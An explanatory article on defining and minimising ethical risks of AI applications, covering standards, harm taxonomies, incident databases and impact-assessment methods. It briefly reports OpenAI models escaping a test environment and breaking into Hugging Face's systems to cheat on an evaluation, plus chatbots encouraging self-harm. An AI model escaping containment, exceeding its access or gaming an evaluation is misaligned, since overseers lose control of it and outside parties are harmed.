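# Minimising the ethical risks and harms of AI applications: the goal and its practical limits

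## What does it mean to minimise the ethical risks of an AI application?

An AI application is an artificial intelligence system put to a particular use, together with its users, its setting and the people its use affects. Minimising its ethical risks means looking for ways it may harm or wrong people and reducing those risks as far as practicable. Governments, standards bodies and companies have all adopted some version of this aim, usually under the name of AI ethics or responsible AI. They agree less on what an ethical risk is, and they also disagree about what it means to minimise one.

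### A tool for checking benefit claims

Suppose a benefits office handles 40,000 claims a year and buys a program that scores each claim on how likely it is to contain an error. Caseworkers stop payment on the highest-scoring claims until somebody has checked them. The trained program that produces the scores is the *model*. The *application* also includes the score at which payment stops, the caseworkers and their workload, the rule that payment stops before the claim is checked, and the claimants. A retailer could use much the same model to check suppliers' invoices, where a mistake would waste somebody's afternoon. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction. Its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a general-purpose model as something that other firms can build into many different systems. The company that built the claims tool is its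 developer, and the office that uses it is the deployer.

The model learned from past investigations, which mostly looked at people with irregular earnings, so it gives such people high scores whether or not their claims contain errors. This is a *hazard*, a feature or situation that could lead to harm, though it has not yet harmed anyone. Then the office stops the payments of a cleaner with three employers and a correct claim, and she falls behind on her rent. That is a *harm*, a setback to someone's interests. Standards often use the wider term "risk source" for any direct or indirect cause of a harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that an inadequate safeguard can itself be a risk source. A caseworker who approves every stop without opening the file would be one.

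A second claimant also has a correct claim and a high score. The office puts a stop on his payments and refuses to tell him why when he asks, but the money still arrives on time because of a clerk's mistake. He has lost nothing, but the office owed him a reason and a chance to answer, and it gave him neither. This breach of what one party owes another is a *wrong*. The cleaner may well have been both harmed and wronged.

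*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The office estimates that the tool will wrongly stop 400 claims a year, or one in every hundred, for about six weeks each. The office then tells caseworkers to phone the claimant before stopping a claim, which lowers the estimate to 100 a year. The risk that remains is called the *residual risk*. Both estimates cover only the hazards the office has identified.

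### What makes a risk an ethical one

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at the Australian research agency CSIRO, looked for a definition of "ethical risk" and found several that are inconsistent with each other. The AI Act doesn't define the term. It defines only "risk", as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds the same wording in ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product safety standards are based. The Act does recognise harms other than injury. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so it covers some wrongs, but only those that are already illegal.

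BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, also covers psychological and social harm. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) quotes the 2016 edition, which defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm. In the paper's example of an imaginary robot teddy bear, one hazard is that a child comes to believe the bear has feelings for her, which physical safety testing would not detect. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given the frequency and severity of exposure to the hazard. Taken literally, this definition accounts for the severity of the exposure but not of the harm, so a passing disappointment and a breakdown could receive the same risk score. The British Standards Institution has since replaced that edition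 with *BS 8611:2023* (BSI, 2023), which still covers psychological and social hazards and makes explicit that physical hazards are ethical hazards too.

The third definition comes from IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021 for handling ethical concerns during system design. It defines ethical risk as a "risk to ethical values", and risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO, the international standards organisation, defines risk the same way in its own vocabulary. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, point out that this effect may be good or bad and that the objectives are broadly those of an organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. A benefits office that aims to cut overpayments could wrongly stop the cleaner's money and see little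 risk to its objectives. IEEE 7000 partly fixes this by replacing objectives with ethical values, but those values are relative to a culture. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the international edition of the standard, requires designers to consider the values of the place where the system will operate. The same tool may therefore carry different ethical risks in two countries, and readers will disagree about whether that is realistic or a loophole.

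Business writing uses the term "ethical risk" even more loosely. One handbook that Douglas and colleagues cite includes fraud, failures to comply with the law and damage to the company's image. These are risks to the organisation. They often accompany risks to other people, but an office can wrong a claimant without damaging its reputation if the claimant never complains.

The EU and British definitions both start from harm, which raises an old difficulty: someone who drives recklessly and hits nobody may have done wrong without doing harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives a sharper example, in which a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices the car. On several plausible accounts, the driver has wronged the pedestrian.

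The harm-based definition does cover the drunk driver, since the probability of harm was high while he was on the road. But it can't distinguish him from an ambulance driver who passes the same pedestrian at the same distance, with the same chance of hitting him, on the way to a heart attack. The probability and severity of harm are the same in both cases, yet only the drunk driver has wronged the pedestrian.

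Douglas and colleagues consider counting wrongs as a kind of harm, since ignoring people's rights is often bad for them, but they cite the ethicist Reid Blackman's warning that this hides cases where someone is wronged without being harmed, or harmed without being wronged. Another option is to treat the risk itself as a harm, which Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls the Harm View. This view is easier to apply to a pedestrian who learns of the near miss and stops walking home at night than to one who never finds out, because the drive changed nothing in his life. Writers on AI confuse harms with wrongs often enough that Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, set out requirements for distinguishing them.

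Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk of an AI system as one that may lead a stakeholder to fall short of an ethical responsibility to another stakeholder. Stakeholders are the people and groups who affect the system or are affected by its use. Some of their responsibilities are to prevent or reduce future harm. Others arise afterwards, when stakeholders may have to explain a decision, accept blame for it or provide compensation. Douglas and colleagues assume that an AI system has no moral agency, so all of these responsibilities fall on people.

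The claims office owes claimants reasons, and the second claimant did not get any, so his case counts under this account even though he lost no money. The paper also describes a person as *at* ethical risk when she depends on someone else's decisions about the system and may be harmed or wronged if that person fails her. The cleaner did not choose the score at which payments stop, and pedestrians do not choose how a self-driving taxi behaves on their street. The paper bases an argument about domination on this dependence.

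Anyone who applies the definition must first settle who owes what to whom, which is often the very thing in dispute. When nobody could reasonably have foreseen a harm, it is also hard to say who failed in a responsibility, even though the cleaner is just as short of her rent. A definition that serves the whole subject needs to cover her case as well as the second claimant's. In that broad sense, an ethical risk is a risk of harming or wronging people, whatever it does to the organisation's money, reputation or legal position.

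### Where the aim comes from

The slogan "do no harm" is an old medical maxim. In the late 1970s bioethicists made it one of four principles, under the name of non-maleficence, alongside respect for autonomy, doing good, and justice. Hospitals and universities put it into practice through research ethics committees, which weigh the dangers of a study before anyone enrols. Winfield and Winkle regard ethical risk assessment as essentially what these committees already do, and see applying it to intelligent machines as the new part.

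The method came from engineering. Safety standards for machinery and medical devices had long required manufacturers to list hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, and the AI Act adopted that approach. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. Technology assessment added a concern for effects on society at large. The United States Congress set up an office for it in 1972 to study the side effects of new technologies while there was still time to steer them. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, but the practice of considering people who never bought the product continued.

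The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the era of "AI Principles" to roughly 2015–20, and *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of high-level documents setting out such principles at nearly 100. The European Commission's expert group published one of the most influential in 2019, with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. These clearly draw on bioethics, although they do not include a separate duty to do good. Such documents were hard to put into practice. Vetter and colleagues, who applied the European guidelines to real medical systems, note that it is not obvious how to implement the recommendation that a system should correspond to the variety of preferences and abilities in society. IEEE 7000 and the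 AI Act are later attempts to turn the principles into procedures.

### The usual cycle

Most of those procedures repeat the same steps: identify the risks, assess them, reduce them, decide whether to go ahead, and monitor what happens. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the AI Act's version, as amended in July 2026, for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It removes or reduces what it can through design, adds controls for what it cannot remove, and gives the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider repeats the process, using data from real use, for as long as the system is in service. Sometimes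 the decision is to drop a function. Winfield and Winkle proposed this for their teddy bear because they judged it so likely that parents would come to rely on it as a child minder. Most applications present no particular risk, according to *Risk levels*, a page on the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, which gives spam filters and product suggestions as examples. Some critics distrust the whole process. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, likens it to whac-a-mole, because after a team deals with one harm, the system that produced it later produces it again.

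### Three ways to minimise

Suppose the office has completed the cycle once and expects to stop 100 claims wrongly each year. Of these, 60 would affect the 2,000 claimants with irregular earnings, whose risk is 30 in 1,000. The other 40 would affect the remaining 38,000 claimants, whose risk is about 1 in 1,000. The developer offers a second setting that ignores earnings patterns. It would wrongly stop 160 claims a year, and every claimant's risk would be 4 in 1,000.

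If minimising means causing the least total harm, and one stopped claim is about as bad as another, the office should keep the first setting. On this reading, the office should also count the harms that the tool prevents. If staff working by hand used to stop 300 claims wrongly, the tool is an improvement even though it still harms people, including some whose claims staff would not have stopped.

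Minimising may instead mean giving each person the least risk. Strictly, neither setting does this, because the second lowers the risk for 2,000 people and raises it for 38,000. In practice, minimising usually means protecting the people most at risk, which favours the second setting even though it stops 60 more claims a year. An office could therefore choose either setting and say it had "minimised harm".

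The remaining reading is that minimising risk means reducing it as far as is practicable, taking cost into account. Perhaps the office could reduce wrongly stopped claims to ten if it hired thirty more people so that two caseworkers could read every file. Under the European Commission's text of Article 9, providers are to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which does not mention money. They can then stop once the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", which leaves room to consider cost. On this reading, the office can call the risk minimised while 100 claimants a year still go six weeks without their money, as long as it can defend not hiring the thirty people.

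## Which harms are counted, and who decides?

The benefits office's estimate of 100 covers only wrongly stopped payments. It leaves out the claimant who got his money but no reasons, and would leave out anyone who heard about the cleaner and decided not to claim. An office that tries to minimise harm works from a list of harms, and it will reduce any harm missing from the list only by luck. Researchers, companies and international bodies have published dozens of these lists, and they disagree about what to include.

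### Five types of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly academic, and sorted the harms they found into five types.

A *representational harm* is a portrayal of a social group that reinforces its low standing. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, searches for first names common among Black people brought up ads containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for names common among white people. Such an ad counts as a harm even if nobody loses a job because of it. An *allocative harm* is the loss of money or an opportunity, as when a recruitment system ranks men's applications above everyone else's. Shelby and colleagues use the term for losses that fall on historically marginalised groups, so the cleaner's stopped payment qualifies only if people with irregular earnings are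 such a group.

A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a product works worse for some groups than for others. Speech recognition systems had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and some users changed the way they talked to be understood. *Interpersonal harms* damage relationships between people, or a person's privacy, health or control over their life. In one case, a woman left a controlling partner, who then began to appear wherever she went. When her car's air conditioning turned off as she drove, she called customer support and learned that a second person was using the car's app.

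*Social system harms* fall on institutions, cultures, economies and the environment. For example, automated accounts can fake mass agreement and sway votes. People usually feel these harms indirectly, and often no single event causes them.

One event can cause several types of harm. If speech recognition garbles a job applicant's video interview, she suffers a quality-of-service harm, and she may also miss out on the job, which is an allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues partly constructed the types themselves. Computing researchers had largely agreed on the names of the representational, allocative and quality-of-service types, but the reviewers assembled the interpersonal type from 66 narrower labels and the social system type from 68.

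### Three layers at which harm arises

Several news outlets once falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon because of an AI-generated picture, and the US stock market briefly dropped. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, would examine such a case at three layers. The *capability* layer concerns what the system can produce, here a convincing fake. The *human interaction* layer concerns what happens when people encounter the output, such as whether they believe the picture, which depends on where they see it and whether it is labelled as synthetic. The *systemic impact* layer covers the surrounding institutions, including whether newsrooms check pictures before publishing them.

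The layers are a guide to where an evaluator should look, and the same harm may show up at all of them. An evaluator who examines only the benefits office's program will count the wrong scores it produces. She could also count how many of those scores caseworkers approve without opening the file, if she watched them work. She would have to look outside the office to find people who have given up claiming benefits.

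### The MIT repository and incident tracker

There are now so many lists of AI risks that some researchers compile them into larger ones, such as the AI Risk Repository at MIT. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, counts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in the repository. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes the current version, which classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The repository also sorts the risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains.

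The table gives a reported case for each domain, though some would fit more than one. The medical record and the Florida arrest come from the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, comes from Domino and Weedon's essay *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026). The rest come from *AIM*, a monitor of news reports run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

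| Domain | What it covers | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, harmful content, unequal performance | New Mexico sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok generated sexual abuse images of children |
| Privacy and security | Leaks, inferences about private life, attacks on AI systems | People in South Korea used AI tools and simple copying to unmask parole records, exposing the data of 507 people |
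| Misinformation | False output and its effect on shared knowledge | An AI scribe added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record |
| Malicious actors | Fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks, weapons | Florida police arrested a man accused of making and sharing fake sexual images of women |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human control over decisions | Parents from eight US states sued Google, alleging that its Gemini tools erode pupils' critical thinking |
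| Socioeconomic and environmental | Inequality, job quality, concentrated power, pollution | Data centres in the United States displaced farmland and raised farmers' energy costs |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities, conflict with human goals | OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation |

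The repository covers things that could go wrong, while the same group's incident tracker rates the severity of harm in reported events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 types of harm, each with five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the types derive from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They include physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights. The MIT group added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

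A language model reads the reports of each incident and assigns the levels. The false medical record would get 13 ratings, most of them presumably "negligible", which also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. According to the *Harm Taxonomy* page, the model's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other, and an article with the evidence is forthcoming. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, however, describes systematic validation as incomplete. Until the evidence is published, small differences between the ratings don't mean much.

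### One arrest under two schemes

On 1 December 2026 the OECD monitor added the arrest of an Indiana state trooper. Prosecutors charged her with official misconduct and fraud over private searches on an AI licence-plate reader, including tracking her ex-husband's car. The entry lists the type of harm as "human or fundamental rights" and the affected party as the general public.

Under Shelby and colleagues' scheme, the trooper's tracking of her ex-husband would be an interpersonal harm. It is a violation of privacy, and it may also be what they call technology-facilitated violence, which includes stalking and monitoring former partners. An official using the OECD's types would group the case with the leaked South Korean parole records, which have the same label, and might ask for tighter control of government data. If the official used Shelby and colleagues' types instead, the case would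 be grouped with that of the man who used the car app, and the first concern might be protecting people from former partners. The OECD's list of affected parties covers the ex-husband only as a member of the public.

The arrest might not count as an AI harm under CSET's definition, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. CSET requires an entity that experienced harm and a direct link between that harm and an AI system's behaviour. The plate reader read plates, as its makers intended, and the trooper was responsible for the rest, so an annotator could reasonably decide that the system's behaviour wasn't the cause. The OECD's definition covers the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, which includes misuse by a police officer. Under the AI Incident Database's own criteria, a system need only be "implicated", and the database includes several similar police cases.

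*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats a variety of taxonomies as useful, because researchers with different questions can apply different ones to the same incidents. This works as long as nobody adds up the results as though they measured the same thing.

### How an event gets into a database

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards is largely automatic. The organisation's experts wrote the definitions, but a language model usually applies them. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. One language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one determines whether the rest are *incidents*, where harm occurred, or *hazards*, where it plausibly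 could. Another model records the type of harm and the people affected.

The harms counted in the AI Incident Database depend on which reports contributors send in, mostly news articles, and which of those editors admit. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions by the middle of 2026, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors sent in stories they happened to come across.

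Both databases depend heavily on the press. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass before it is counted. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and keep a record that reaches a person willing to report it. The report then has to be found and judged to fit the database's definition. A shocking output from an American chatbot will pass easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, because no single applicant can afford to pursue it and no journalist hears of it.

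Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, add that sensational subjects such as deepfake impersonation may be over-reported, while companies have little reason to publish problems they find in their own testing. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. That share must reflect both how many fakes people make and how readily news outlets report them.

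Double counting is worst in the automatic monitor. It collects articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries, even though court cases and investigations can generate coverage for years. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 that linked chatbots to self-harm and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend, three individual cases remained. Harms can also be undercounted, since an entry in the AI Incident Database sometimes represents hundreds of separate harms.

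Incident trackers mostly miss slow harms. A translation agency may lose a little work to AI every month without any single event that a reporter could cover. The *Harm Taxonomy* page gives job displacement as an example of what the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* can't capture, because the tracker rates individual incidents. In an older version of the tracker, only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. A slow harm can be recorded if somebody writes an article summing it up, as happened in the OECD's monitor with data centres and the loss of farmland across the United States. The monitor counts that loss as one incident, the same as some fake pictures of two South Korean actors on a date.

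### Current counts, and why they are not rates

The newest incident on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026 was number 1,697. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incident numbers between the start of May and the end of July. A new number can refer to an older event. One issued in September 2026 concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest was in the news in October 2022.

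The OECD's monitor held about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,048 when its latest entries dated from mid-September, an increase of roughly 33 a day. The total includes hazards, which made up more than a third of entries when Mengesha and colleagues checked in mid-2026. One hazard from December, a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, adds one to the total. So does an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks, listed the same day, that affected 4,600 people and organisations.

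A rate of harm needs a denominator, such as the number of decisions a system made or conversations it held. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use goes wrong. If the benefits office handled twice as many claims with the same tool, it would wrongly stop twice as many payments even though the error rate stayed the same. If a newspaper then covered the problem, more people might report errors, and the recorded number could rise tenfold.

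They tried to separate these factors for conversations in which Americans turned to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve over the same period, which on its own would suggest that chatbots had become far more dangerous. The estimates are rough, since they apply OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, and the calculation gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell. Still, they can help distinguish growth in use from a change in risk, which incident counts alone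 cannot do.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. These shares show what the media are paying attention to, but they are no substitute for data on the harms themselves. Legal duties to report incidents might eventually supply better data, but so far they cover few systems and don't generally require publication.

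The choice of incidents also affects who appears to be harmed. Li and colleagues examined 499 generative AI incidents and found that most of the harm fell on people and organisations that were not using the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, which is plausible, although the two studies also classified their incidents differently. Anyone who relied on the earlier result to plan protections for generative AI would focus on users, even though most of the harm in the generative AI incidents fell on others.

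### Present harms and future catastrophe

Li and colleagues distinguish existing risks, which have already caused harm, from existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They accept that existential risks deserve some investment, but in practice they would put existing risks first because these are already hurting people, will probably persist, and can build up into something worse.

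The risk of extinction has to be assessed before any extinction can appear in an incident database. If risk combines likelihood with severity, a fairly unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a great many stopped payments. The comparison then depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and past incidents provide only indirect evidence of that. People who distrust the estimates think real victims are being neglected in favour of imagined ones, while those who find the estimates credible think that relying on a list of past harms leaves everyone unprepared for a catastrophe of a different kind.

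Part of the dispute is over money and attention, which one cause can take from the other. The two causes also overlap more than one would expect from the argument. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company in the present and is also evidence about how well developers could contain a more capable system.

### Individuals, groups and other species

Incident databases favour harms to identifiable people, and there is a case for this because such harms are easier to remedy. A claimant can show that her payment stopped, identify who stopped it and ask for compensation, but when public trust declines, it is much harder to say who owes what to whom. Weidinger and colleagues note, however, that an effect may be too small to detect in any one user and still matter across a society. If every employer in a town buys the same screening program, an applicant it misjudges may find no work there, even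 though each employer has turned down only one candidate.

Li and colleagues found a harm of this kind that their sources had not named. Several magazines closed their online submissions because editors could not cope with the volume of poor AI-written work. One bad story takes an editor a few minutes to deal with, so it would barely count in a list of harms to individuals, but the closures affect every writer who wanted to submit work.

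Animals appear on the lists less often than groups do. In one of Li and colleagues' incidents, a chatbot convinced its user to have their dog put down. The researchers lacked detail, so they assumed the worst, that the decision was mistaken, and recorded a significant harm to the user. None of the seven kinds of affected party in their scheme is an animal. The MIT repository has subdomains for environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, but none for animals. The OECD's entry on farmland mentions effects on livestock but lists only workers and the general public as affected parties.

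Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites surveys of AI ethics guidelines in which only 16% to 26% explicitly address other species, sustainability or ecosystems. She argues that those that do mostly value nature for what it does for people. She also argues that narrow accounting hides environmental damage. For example, automation cuts a vehicle's operational emissions by 21% on average, but it also makes travel easier, so people drive more. Once manufacturing and the extra driving are included, autonomous electric vehicles may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric ones.

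Human-centred lists of harms can cover damage to ecosystems that people depend on, such as pollution in a river that supplies a town. They leave out an animal's suffering when it affects no human being. Anyone who says the lists cover all the damage that matters must therefore assume that such suffering doesn't matter, which is a moral position that people can build into a taxonomy without arguing for it.

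### Naming a risk as a choice

In September 2026, after leaders of the top AI companies had spent two weeks warning about future catastrophe, Domino and Weedon objected to how people were discussing risk. They argued that much of the discussion treats risk as an objective property of an AI model, even though somebody has chosen what to name, measure and address. Companies write risk taxonomies partly to set their own priorities and satisfy regulators. If risk is seen as lying inside the model, the company that built it and the experts who test it seem the natural people to manage it. Questions about the rights of those affected, and about what anyone owes them afterwards, then receive less attention, so choosing which risks to name also means choosing whom to protect.

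Domino and Weedon use the Hugging Face break-in as one example. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, although it described several human decisions about the set-up that had contributed. OpenAI later acknowledged that in May an internal team had spotted an agent from the experiment using the internet. A story about a rogue agent leads to better containment, but Domino and Weedon want people to also look at who designed the exercise and what it meant for users and other platforms.

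They are right that word choice affects who gets asked to act, but that doesn't make technical accounts of risk mistaken. The models did break into Hugging Face, however the incident is described, and better containment would have helped. Their argument is more persuasive about what the lists omit than about what they include.

The usual reply is that a shared list makes omissions visible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists helping to identify gaps as one of the repository's purposes. A critic who has all 24 definitions can see that a company's own list has nothing on job quality and ask why. Shelby and colleagues observe that without any list, the choice of harms depends on what the people in the meeting happen to think of. They also admit that a taxonomy can narrow its users' imagination, since a team that has filled in every category may feel that it has finished.

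Another weakness of the reply is that the MIT group built its repository from published frameworks. Comparing a framework with the repository will show which harms it omits that others include, but is much less useful for finding a harm that none of them mentions. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their review, which reflects mainly Eurocentric scholarship and leaves out the work of community advocates. The benefits office's claimants have probably never published a risk framework, and a harm that only they have noticed could be missing from all 74 frameworks.

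## How do organisations look for harms before deployment?

An organisation can use published lists as reminders of what to check, but it still has to work out which harms a particular application could cause, including any not on a list. It usually does this with an *impact assessment*, a structured written review of whom a system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. A thorough assessment draws on workshops, interviews and tests as well as paperwork.

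In this invented example, a tenants' advice charity has four advisers who answer 12,000 calls a year, while another 8,000 callers give up waiting. The charity wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about repairs, deposits, rent increases and eviction. It would buy the model from a supplier, and the chatbot would draw on the charity's own guides to housing law. Under that law, which is also invented, tenants have 14 days to contest an eviction notice, or 7 if the landlord lives in the same building.

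### Describing the use and the alternatives

Because "helping tenants" is too vague to assess, the charity writes that the chatbot will give general information on four topics, in three languages, at any hour, and that it won't contact landlords or represent anyone in court. If a manager later suggests letting landlords use it too, it will be clear that the assessment didn't cover that use.

The charity then considers other ways to help the 8,000 people who give up. It could hire a fifth adviser or call people back. It could also publish an online form where people enter when the notice arrived and whether the landlord lives in the building, and fixed rules determine the deadline. People couldn't use the form to ask about a broken boiler, but it would never give them a made-up deadline. Or the chatbot could draft answers for an adviser to check.

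Teams often decide to build an AI system without first comparing it with alternatives. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) borrow the designer Bill Buxton's distinction between making the right thing and making the thing right. They argue that work on responsible AI has mostly done the latter, by improving systems that somebody had already decided to build. They cite research finding that ethical problems are often infeasible to fix once a model has been trained and deployed. In their exercise, a team compares several ideas for their benefits and for their technical, financial, ethical and user-acceptance risks. The aim was to cover 10 to 20 ideas in no more than two hours. Professionals who tried the exercise were open to it and picked out ideas they considered low in risk and high in benefit. The exercise ended at selection, so it didn't test whether those ideas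 would have caused less harm in use.

An honest comparison also has to be made early, because staff are unlikely to conclude that the form would have been enough once the charity has signed a two-year contract with the supplier.

### Listing people and imagining harms

Next the charity lists the people the chatbot could affect. *Harms modelling* is a workshop method for listing these people and imagining what could happen to them. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* starts with customers and then turns to everyone else, with the same questions about each group: what they value, how they should benefit and how the technology could harm them. For the charity, "everyone else" includes the children of a tenant who loses her home, landlords the chatbot wrongly accuses of breaking the law, and callers with no internet access, who may wait longer if the charity cuts its phone hours.

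The team then fills in four sentence templates, which cover intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. Under intended use, the chatbot correctly helps a tenant write a complaint about damp, and her landlord retaliates by raising the rent. Under unintended use, a woman asks how to take a violent partner off the lease, and he finds the conversation on their shared phone. Under system error, the chatbot might tell a tenant she has 14 days to contest a notice when she has 7. Under misuse, a landlord could ask it which threats are most likely to make a tenant leave without going to court.

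The first of these harms is easy to miss because it occurs without any malfunction, so a team that looked only for wrong answers would not record it. But people fill in the templates from what they already know, and a team that does not know that some tenants share a phone with the person they are in dispute with will miss that harm. Some teams now use software to suggest harms, and the results need separate examination.

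### The premortem

In a *premortem*, a team assumes that its project has already failed and asks why. This makes doubts easier to voice, because naming a flaw is part of the exercise rather than a sign of disloyalty. *Foresight for ethical AI* (Dorton, Ministero and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Each person has two minutes to write down reasons for the failure. A facilitator then goes round the room, taking one reason at a time until everyone's list is used up. Some versions add a round on how to prevent each failure.

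At the charity, the facilitator asks staff to imagine that it is a year after launch and the trustees have just shut the chatbot down. The receptionist writes that tenants were printing out its answers and showing them to judges as the charity's official advice. An adviser writes that the law changed in April and nobody updated the guides. The finance officer points out that the grant paying for the person who updates them ends in March. None of these problems is a fault in the model, and the developer would probably not have thought of them.

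Dorton and colleagues say that premortems are good at finding this kind of risk, which arises where people and technology meet. They examine predictive policing, in which police forces use software to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it, and list four factors behind the harm it did. Officers entered data badly, some data was deliberately manipulated, biased records were treated as objective, and nobody had told officers what to do with the forecasts. Premortems on other projects had identified risks similar to three of the four. This is encouraging, but the comparison was made in hindsight. Nobody had run a premortem on the policing software and then checked it against what happened. Dorton and colleagues also say the method won't produce a complete list of risks.

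### Scoring each harm

After these exercises the charity has 60 possible harms and too few staff to deal with them all at once. Many organisations would put them on a grid. The assessor rates each harm's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two ratings, and starts with the highest score.

Suppose a tenant with a faulty boiler asks how to get it repaired. The chatbot helps her write to her landlord but doesn't tell her to turn the boiler off and get out, and she dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. The charity thinks this very unlikely, so the risk scores 1 × 5 = 5. The chatbot also makes nearly every user enter their postcode twice, which scores 5 × 1 = 5, so the grid gives both problems equal priority.

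If the death would happen once in 20 years and the postcode problem 5,000 times a year, one death is in effect equal to 100,000 repeated postcodes on the grid. Perhaps somebody could defend such a ratio, but nobody at the charity chose this one.

The trouble is that the ratings are ranks. They put harms in order without saying how far apart they are, just as second place in a race doesn't mean taking twice as long as the winner. Multiplying them treats the gaps as if they meant something. Compare two more of the charity's harms:

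| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Severity if the scale runs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant misses the deadline and loses her home | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Badly worded letter delays the return of a deposit | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

With the usual numbers, the deposit ranks first. If the charity instead numbers the same five severity levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the lost home ranks first, even though the order of the levels and the harms themselves are unchanged.

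Multiplying likelihood by severity also favours the middle of the grid. Suppose each step up either scale means ten times as likely or ten times as bad. Then harms rated 1 and 5, 3 and 3, and 5 and 1 all have the same expected harm, because a step down on one scale cancels a step up on the other, but their scores are 5, 9 and 5. With steps like these, the assessor should add the ranks instead. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and that they can do worse than chance when frequent harms are mild and rare ones severe, which is roughly the pattern in many applications.

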